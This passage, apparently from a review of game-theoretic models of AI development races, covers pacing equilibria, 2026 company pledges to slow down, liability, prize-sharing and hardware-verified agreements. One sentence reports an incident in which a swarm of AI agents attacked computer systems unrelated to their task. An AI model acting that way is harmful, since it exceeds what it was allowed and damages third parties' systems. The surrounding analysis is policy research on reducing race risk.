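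A commenter on the post questions whether that ratio holds for individual leaders. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as a chance to live almost indefinitely instead of dying. For that leader, the benefit of winning could be about as large as the harm from the catastrophe, which would return the threshold to 50 percent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that is about to lose the race has a reason to start a war first. Racing could therefore lead to war before anyone has deployed superintelligence.

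Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear when Root adds existential risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation. If every further step by either country adds to the danger, a country that stops reduces the total even while its rival continues, so these risks need not cancel in the way Tan describes.

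The number of possible deployers also matters, since one is enough to end everyone else's restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of a programme's 71 rivals independently had a 2 percent chance of deploying, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one did. Most of those programmes probably could not build a dangerous system, so the number of possible deployers is smaller, but it may grow as the technology becomes cheaper.

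The behaviour of states and companies so far does not settle which game they are in. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of extinction. The cancellation result predicts this, but so does a coordination game in which each side expects the other to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the racers may be mistaken about their own interests. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities hurry gives a city no evidence about what is inside. The analogy leaves out that, in a shared catastrophe, soldiers from a rival's horse would also attack the cities that had kept their gates shut.

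Roussel and colleagues interpret the same years more hopefully. They note that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and that ten countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. They take these as signs that governments' estimates of C are rising. But a government can sign a declaration and fund an institute without slowing down, and in their Trust world a higher C alone does not move states from mutual racing to a mutual pause.

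Statements by company leaders are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei expressed conditional support for a pause. That fits a coordination game, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. If a company were sure that all the others had stopped, it would stop too in a coordination game but keep going in a prisoner's dilemma.

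## Holding back over time when rivals can watch and respond

Conditional support for a pause, like that of Hassabis and Amodei, is useful only if a company can see what its rivals are doing and respond. Most of the models so far allow little of this, because the rivals choose only once or, as in the central model, cannot react to past attempts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and adjust their speed at every moment.

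### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm that has paused can resume at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so it never falls. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. It advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change.

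There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may rise with the distance from the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove this hazard at once, because the existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns

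profit = exp(own effect × own capability − rival effect × rival's capability).

A firm's own advance raises its profits by more than its rival's advance lowers them, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount later profits. The only harm they consider is their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to others.

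Unlike in the central model, no firm ever wins this race outright. A firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business, so it can still respond.

One of the paper's charts uses an own effect of 2, a rival effect of 1, a discount rate of 3 and a safety speed of one half. The hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.41 for each unit of distance above the threshold. These illustrative values describe impatient firms, which value a profit one unit of time away at only 5 percent of the same profit today.

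### What pacing and racing are worth

In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race until they reach the threshold, then advance with it at the safety speed. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because a long wait would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the hazard anyway. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader picks the best moment to slow down so that it can.

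Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace forever, they run no risk, and their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. As a multiple of its current rate of profit, each firm's payoff is

1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40.

If both race forever, their profits grow twice as fast, but they move steadily away from safety. The chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 80 percent, and a disaster is eventually certain. Racing is worth 0.345, so two firms that could commit to a joint choice would pace and be 16 percent better off.

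Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which joint racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard. In the example, racing under a constant hazard h would be worth 1/(3 − 1 + h), which equals 0.345 when h is 0.90.

### When each is an equilibrium

The payoffs of 0.40 and 0.345 tell the firms which outcome they would choose jointly. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on what one firm could gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs:

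lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (own effect − rival effect)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × own effect.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above the upper cutoff | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Racing adds 0.5 to a firm's speed compared with pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which offsets a hazard of up to 0.5. The same threshold determines whether pacing is an equilibrium, because if one firm breaks away, its rival immediately matches it, so the first firm gains no lead and ends up in a joint race.

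The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's speed is then fixed, so racing adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the growth of the leader's profits. Slowing down, even briefly, is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 1. The distance between the cutoffs comes entirely from the rival effect. The more the firms hurt each other by advancing, the wider the range in which they can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

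At 0.90, the example falls in the middle region, although pacing is worth more than racing. To illustrate the problem, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader at the threshold and a follower 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the safety speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. By the paper's formulas, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if the follower then paces too, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345.

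The leader therefore loses little by slowing down. With these numbers, slowing down is better than racing forever if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will join in. But the leader cannot tell whether the follower will join in until the follower catches up, because it behaves the same way until then in either case.

Firms also have to hold back early. If the hazard were a constant 0.90 everywhere above the threshold, two firms level with each other that had raced for more than about 0.12 units of time would do better to keep racing than to pause until safety caught up.

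### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm gains little by racing when the safety speed is close to the top speed. With a constant hazard of 0.4 and the other values unchanged, only racing is an equilibrium at a safety speed of 0.5. At 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is an equilibrium.

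In the central model, a safer weak version could end mutual waiting by making early deployment less dangerous. In this model, faster safety progress lets careful firms move faster. A single jump in the threshold would help less, because the firms would race up to the new level and then face the same cutoffs as before.

Faster progress does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance, as in the worked example, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. This limit falls only to 4 as the safety speed approaches 1.

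Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because the danger is then greatest late in a race. If the discount rate in the example fell from 3 to 2, the effective hazard would rise from 0.90 to 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, and joint racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant.

### Agreements that depend on past conduct

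These results are for Markov-perfect equilibria, as in the central model, but the restriction is less limiting here. A firm that races in this model becomes visibly more capable, so its rival can respond, whereas a failed attempt in the central model leaves no trace.

Fudenberg and Koh also study all subgame-perfect equilibria. In these, each firm can base its behaviour on everything that has happened so far, and its strategy must be a best response after every possible history. For example, a firm can pace until either firm stops pacing, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to joint racing. With the profits described above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so threats to respond to past conduct do not widen the range in which the firms can pace permanently.

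Below the lower cutoff, threats may not help. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with both firms on the threshold is a permanent race. With an own effect of 2 and a rival effect of 1, discounting is heavy enough when the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5.

The paper also derives a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. If a firm pauses, its rival still has a selfish reason to avoid a disaster, which would end the rival's profits too. Pausing therefore guarantees the firm a minimum payoff, and repeating the argument from earlier points in the race can raise that minimum. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms get less than this minimum. The ceiling holds if the discount rate exceeds the own effect, safety moves at more than half the top speed, and the firms start level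 on the threshold.

The ceiling can be too loose to rule anything out. Several of the paper's charts use a safety speed of 0.9 and a hazard that rises by 4.8 per unit of distance. With those values and the same profits and discount rate as above, the ceiling is at least as high as the risk from both firms racing at full speed.

Cooperation can be more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing above the threshold while the other waits, and any departure from this pattern sets off a permanent race. The equilibrium requires a constant hazard between the two cutoffs and firms patient enough that the discount rate plus the hazard is less than the own effect. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

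### Capabilities that rivals cannot see yet

AI companies often have internal systems more capable than those they have released. In an extension of the model, a new capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret until its first undisclosed advances become visible. Its rival will race in response, but can never close the existing gap.

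The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. The values are calculated from the paper's formula, using constant hazards and the example's profits, discount rate and safety speed.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag, in units of time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is never an equilibrium |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A firm that races unseen for 0.61 units of time builds a lead of about 0.3, which raises its profits 84 percent above the pacing level. At a hazard of 0.9, this gain just compensates it for the danger and the race that follows. Both firms racing is an equilibrium however long it takes a firm to notice that its rival is racing.

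Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, disclosure could make a close race more dangerous, but the rivals had no later chance to respond to each other.

The extension assumes that an undeployed model is harmless. If undeployed models could cause a disaster, a secret racer would face the danger sooner, which would make secret racing less tempting. Its rival would also be in danger without knowing it.

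### A slower pace compared with a weaker version

Pacing and partial deployment are both intermediate options, but they have opposite effects on restraint. In the central model, partial deployment makes mutual waiting harder to sustain. In the pacing example, two firms that stopped on the threshold forever would each receive about 0.333, less than the 0.345 from racing, so both would race if stopping for good were the only alternative. The option of a slower pace, worth 0.40, makes restraint attractive.

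A firm that advances at the safety speed adds no risk and cannot win anything outright, unlike a state that deploys partially. The firm's rival can advance just as fast.

Rivals' ability to respond also affects whether firms hold back. In Polborn's model, complete safety cannot be sustained when the danger rises only gradually at first. The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example also starts from zero, yet it is an equilibrium for firms to pace themselves exactly at the threshold, because rivals immediately match any firm that crosses it, leaving that firm with no advantage.

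All this requires the firms to know where the threshold is. If they thought they were at it but were a little above it, they would run a small risk at every moment, and the risk would accumulate much as it does over repeated partial attempts.

In the model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, and that current models are far more informative. If safety research depends on capable models, stopping completely would slow the threshold as well, which is a further reason to slow down rather than stop.

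### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They describe each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This pressure would exist both in the middle region, where each firm races because it expects the other to, and below the lower cutoff, where pacing is not an equilibrium.

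Amodei's essay followed in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

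Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support as well, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, firms that care only about profit prefer joint pacing whenever the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff, so executives could make such statements without any concern for the public.

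Both companies also say they have delayed some of their own work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

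Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. His proposal is closer to pacing than to the waiting in the central model.

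OpenAI's proposal resembles the moving threshold even more closely. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Everybody can see the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but OpenAI concedes that interpreting its standards would take some judgement. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures.

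### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how long these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The rest of the company's research continues during the delay.

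The waiting periods have more effect. If the 14-day wait stayed in place as AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

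Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, so their result is not an independent check. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say this is because researchers would carry on with the best model already available, which is only slightly behind the newest. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

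Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely postpone the danger, which depends on whoever is at the frontier. Anthropic was also improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate reported by WSOC-TV.

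### What the delays reveal about the equilibrium

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which some commentators contrasted with Amodei's call for restraint. But in the pacing profile, a follower is supposed to race until it catches up, so the releases would fit either equilibrium if Google were behind. Releases are also weak evidence of how fast a company is developing its next model. A better test would be whether a company slows down after catching up with a rival that has already slowed.

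Anthropic's delay is just as hard to interpret. A leader might slow down because it hopes its rival will too, or because the hazard is so high that slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never stops. It might also have reasons outside the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original date or the delay. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect the AI model from theft, and it launched new models in September and November.

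The stock market's reaction is not clear evidence of what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day.

An equilibrium depends on what each company would do if its rivals behaved differently. A single sequence of events rarely reveals this, but conditional commitments reveal more of it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. The newsletter dismissed the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. Matching pledges from all the leading companies could still help in the middle region, where the obstacle is what each company expects the others to do. Below the lower cutoff, each company would have a reason to break its pledge.

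OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company cannot match its rivals' restraint if it cannot observe it. Anthropic's hold on general releases may reduce misuse, but it could add to this problem because it widens the gap between what the company has built and what its rivals can see. Embedded evaluators could narrow that gap if they reported what they found.

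Companies may also imitate each other's speed. Anthropic hopes to set off a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety encourages others to compete on both.

Lifland would hold back more than Amodei would. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China seemed determined to race anyway.

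This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which the leader slows down to find out whether the follower will slow down too. The leader gives up about 1.5 percent of its payoff if the follower keeps racing. The loss is so small because the leader only earns lower profits if the follower catches up. If the first to reach superintelligence could shut everyone else out, a government that slowed down while its rival kept racing might have no chance to resume.

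## Liability, prize-sharing and verified agreements

A pause can show each rival how the others respond, but it doesn't reduce the gain from going first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan therefore expects little from voluntary pauses and proposes changing the payoffs instead. Governments could charge whoever deploys an unsafe system or give the loser part of the prize. They could also try to reduce the hostility that makes losing so bad, or verify that they are all holding back.

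### The planner's benchmark

Tan compares the race with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up both states' payoffs. The prize counts once, however the states divide it, but the catastrophe counts twice because both suffer it. With V as the value of the AGI, s as the chance that it is safe, D as each state's loss from a catastrophe and I as the cost of deploying, the planner deploys only if V exceeds

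[I + 2(1 − s)D] / s.

When I is 10, s is 0.8 and D is 1,000, this threshold is 512.5. A state that expects its rival to deploy also deploys at any value above 12.5, the preemption threshold. Even a state with no rival to fear would deploy at any value above 262.5, the survival threshold, because it ignores the other state's loss.

Even the planner's threshold is too low if anyone else would suffer. If ten countries each stood to lose 1,000, the threshold would be about 2,500.

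### Making the deployer pay

Suppose that a state has to pay a liability P if its AGI causes a catastrophe. Only the deployer pays, so this cost does not cancel when a state compares leading with following. If the winner takes the whole prize, the preemption threshold becomes

[I + (1 − s)P] / s,

which equals the planner's threshold when P is 2D, or 2,000 in the example.

A liability of D is too small in a race, because the deployer's own loss cancels out and the liability has to make up for that as well as cover the rival's loss. D would be enough for a state deciding alone, since that state already bears its own loss and needs to be charged only for its rival's.

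The smaller charge would still help states that trust each other. With P at 1,000, both states waiting is an equilibrium when the AGI is worth up to 512.5, the value above which the planner would deploy. But above 262.5, each state would deploy if it expected the other to. Doubling P removes that reason to deploy, but it can also deter too much. Both states might then wait when the AGI is worth between 512.5 and 762.5, although the planner would deploy.

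Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that the state hand over the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The state would forfeit the money if it deployed the technology without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

This answer works, but its charge differs from the one in Tan's equations, which the deployer pays only after a catastrophe. A forfeit that the state loses whether or not a catastrophe follows can be much smaller. In the example, a forfeit of 400 would raise the preemption threshold to 512.5. If the money would be worthless to the state after a catastrophe, the same threshold would require a forfeit of 500. The forfeit deters because a state that deployed successfully would miss the money. It is in effect a fine for skipping certification, and it protects nobody if the certifier approves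 an unsafe system.

Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of 2D for a global catastrophe, and recommends collecting as much as possible. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit only has to exceed the gain from going first. For an AGI worth 100, that gain is 70, however bad the catastrophe would be. The difficulty returns when the prize is large. Tan admits that a state might give up its deposit for total strategic dominance, and a state with that much power could probably take the deposit back.

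Courts and regulators could enforce such a charge on companies, but rival states have no authority above them. For companies, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using tort law, under which people sue for harm. He explains in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damages would already bankrupt it. He wants courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, for near misses. In a near miss, an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for but that is linked to harm it could not pay for.

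Both Weil and Tan assume that preventing small disasters also prevents large ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small disasters without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he adds that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are likely to come without warning, and that a laboratory cannot reasonably be held liable for harm that follows when its progress makes others hurry.

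Other critics accept liability only as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core policy problem.

Insurance could make larger awards collectable, but only up to a limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could mostly cover losses of up to about $20 billion, and treats existential risks as commercially uninsurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies could insure each other, with the rest of the industry paying any damages that would bankrupt the company at fault. That would compensate victims, but in Tan's model it would weaken deterrence, because if two rivals split the damages equally regardless of who caused the disaster, the cost would lower both payoffs by the same amount and cancel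 out again.

### Sharing the prize

Prize-sharing reduces the gain from going first directly. If the loser receives a share k of the AGI's value, the preemption and survival thresholds are equal when

I / (1 − 2k) = [I + (1 − s)D] / (1 − k).

Solving for k gives

k = (1 − s)D / [I + 2(1 − s)D].

In the example, this is 200/410, or 48.8 percent. Tan gets the same formula by setting the preemption threshold equal to the planner's. The derivations agree because leading and following are both worth 0 where the first two thresholds meet, so the planner's total is also 0.

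| Loser's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 350 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| 50% | Never deploys to preempt | 525 |

Even a generous split achieves little if it is unequal. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to 25. The required share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse, and is 49.4 percent when D is 2,000. At exactly one half, each state would rather let the other pay for deployment, so even a safe AGI might not be deployed until one of them volunteers. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little, because delay does less harm than catastrophe.

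A modest share is more useful when combined with liability. If the loser receives 25 percent, the liability needed to reach the planner's threshold falls from 2,000 to 975.

Gan's model of three competing laboratories can be used to compare liability with removing the reward for speed. When racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule on research effort would reduce the risk to about 6 percent. If each laboratory had an equal chance of the commercial prize however fast it worked, the risk would be 12 percent. If speed still won the prize but each laboratory counted the losses it imposed on the others, as under an ideal liability rule, the risk would be 33 percent. When racing carries only a 25 percent risk, ideal liability does slightly better than removing the reward for speed, leaving a risk of about 8 percent rather than about 10 percent.

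Publishing every discovery immediately would have both effects in Gan's model, because no laboratory could get ahead and each laboratory's work would move all of them forward. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals.

One proposal for sharing the prize is a windfall clause, in which each competitor promises in advance to give away part of its gains if it wins. A court could hold a company to such a promise. A treaty between states would be much harder to enforce, because the winner would have to share its gains after it had won. In Tan's model, AGI gives the winner dominance in every domain, so the loser could not force it to share. Military dominance is also harder to divide than money.

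### Reducing enmity

Sharing the prize can reduce enmity. In the central model's running example, giving the loser 37.5 percent of the prize would lower enmity from 0.5 to 0.154, where mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium. Tan's share has to be larger than this, partly because it must stop a state from deploying even when it expects its rival to deploy.

Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never increases the overall disaster risk, as long as the states play the lowest-risk equilibrium. They call this finding robust but do not state it as a formal proposition. Unlike a safety improvement, lower enmity does not change the odds of each attempt. It only makes the attempt less worthwhile, because the state has less to fear from losing.

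Reducing enmity lowers the risk in jumps. In a race between a leader and a laggard in the running example, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.8 stops the laggard from gambling and cuts the overall risk from 44 to 7 percent. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.2 has no effect on the risk, but going from 0.2 to 0.15 removes what remains. Diplomats could therefore improve relations for years without making the race any safer, and then see a small further improvement make a large difference. Even at 0.15, the states would have to trust each other to wait.

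Goodwill can't be enforced, but Stafford and colleagues suggest institutions that build trust between the rivals, or a mix of rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying. Other countries could help with either. However, they also describe enmity as a measure of how desperate states are to win, and friendlier relations may not make a state less desperate. If losing the race means losing its sovereignty, as Tan assumes, a state has reason to fear defeat even by a friendly rival.

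Lower enmity does have one drawback, which is that small safety improvements become more likely to backfire through risk compensation.

### Agreements that rivals can check

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. An agreement to limit speed might conflict with competition law, and even the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

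*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a stricter agreement between states. The proposed device, called a flexHEG, is a second processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block uses that the agreement forbids.

In their model, two powers already have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1. If one side breaks it, the other finds out and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability q, and winning is worth W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

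W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They think flexHEGs could expose a breach quickly enough to leave both sides with roughly even odds, which would keep q well below this threshold.

The table shows how the limit on q changes with the other two numbers.

| Chance of catastrophe | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
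|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 70% | 53% | 35% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| 20% | 83% | 63% | 42% |
| 33% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The chance of catastrophe affects the limit less than the value of winning does. Halving the chance from 10 to 5 percent lowers the limit only to 0.70, whereas raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it to 0.56. Where the limit is below 0.50, even immediate detection would not make the agreement hold. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 on the assumption that states care much less about gaining territory and resources than about keeping what they have. If states valued each extra gain equally, they estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10.

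They also write that the agreement is stable at any q once p exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. With W at 1.5, the agreement is therefore stable at any q once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 33 percent, rather than the 67 percent implied by 1/W.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If defeat were worth 0.5, the limit on q would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. A less painful defeat makes cheating more attractive in this model, because a state that keeps the agreement runs no risk of defeat. In the central model, where a state that waits may lose, a less painful defeat encourages restraint.

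The design of the agreement also affects the odds. If the chips only report violations, both sides keep powerful hardware that they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. With chips that block violations, a state that got around the block could race while its rival's chips were still restricted.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the cost of monitoring. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

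The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during a pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power would have kept growing. Inspectors would have to work harder to catch it in time, and no country would pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

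Gan's model also suggests that more danger doesn't always make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie assume that a betrayed state will race, but Gan finds that when racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused, so its threat to race deters nobody. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. When racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days at the original monitoring cost.

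Enforcement would require a large organisation. Aarne and Petrie envisage an international body that sets the chip design, watches the factories and keeps a register of chips, while national intelligence agencies look for secret data centres. If inspectors thoroughly tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Member states would still have to punish violations themselves. If the chips needed regular updates to their rules to keep working, a state that refused to approve an update might be able to shut down everybody's chips.

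Verification technology is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development, although some existing chips have counters that engineers could adapt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines the technical feasibility of verification but leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may prove harder. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security, but his monitoring costs do not include that danger.

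Tan also objects that, under reliable monitoring, a state that saw its rival approaching a usable AGI might deploy its own unsafe version first to avoid certain defeat. Tan would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing. This combination also strengthens the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model. If the winner of a race had to give the loser 0.25 from its payoff of 1.5, a state would need an 86 percent chance of winning, instead of 74 percent, for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile.
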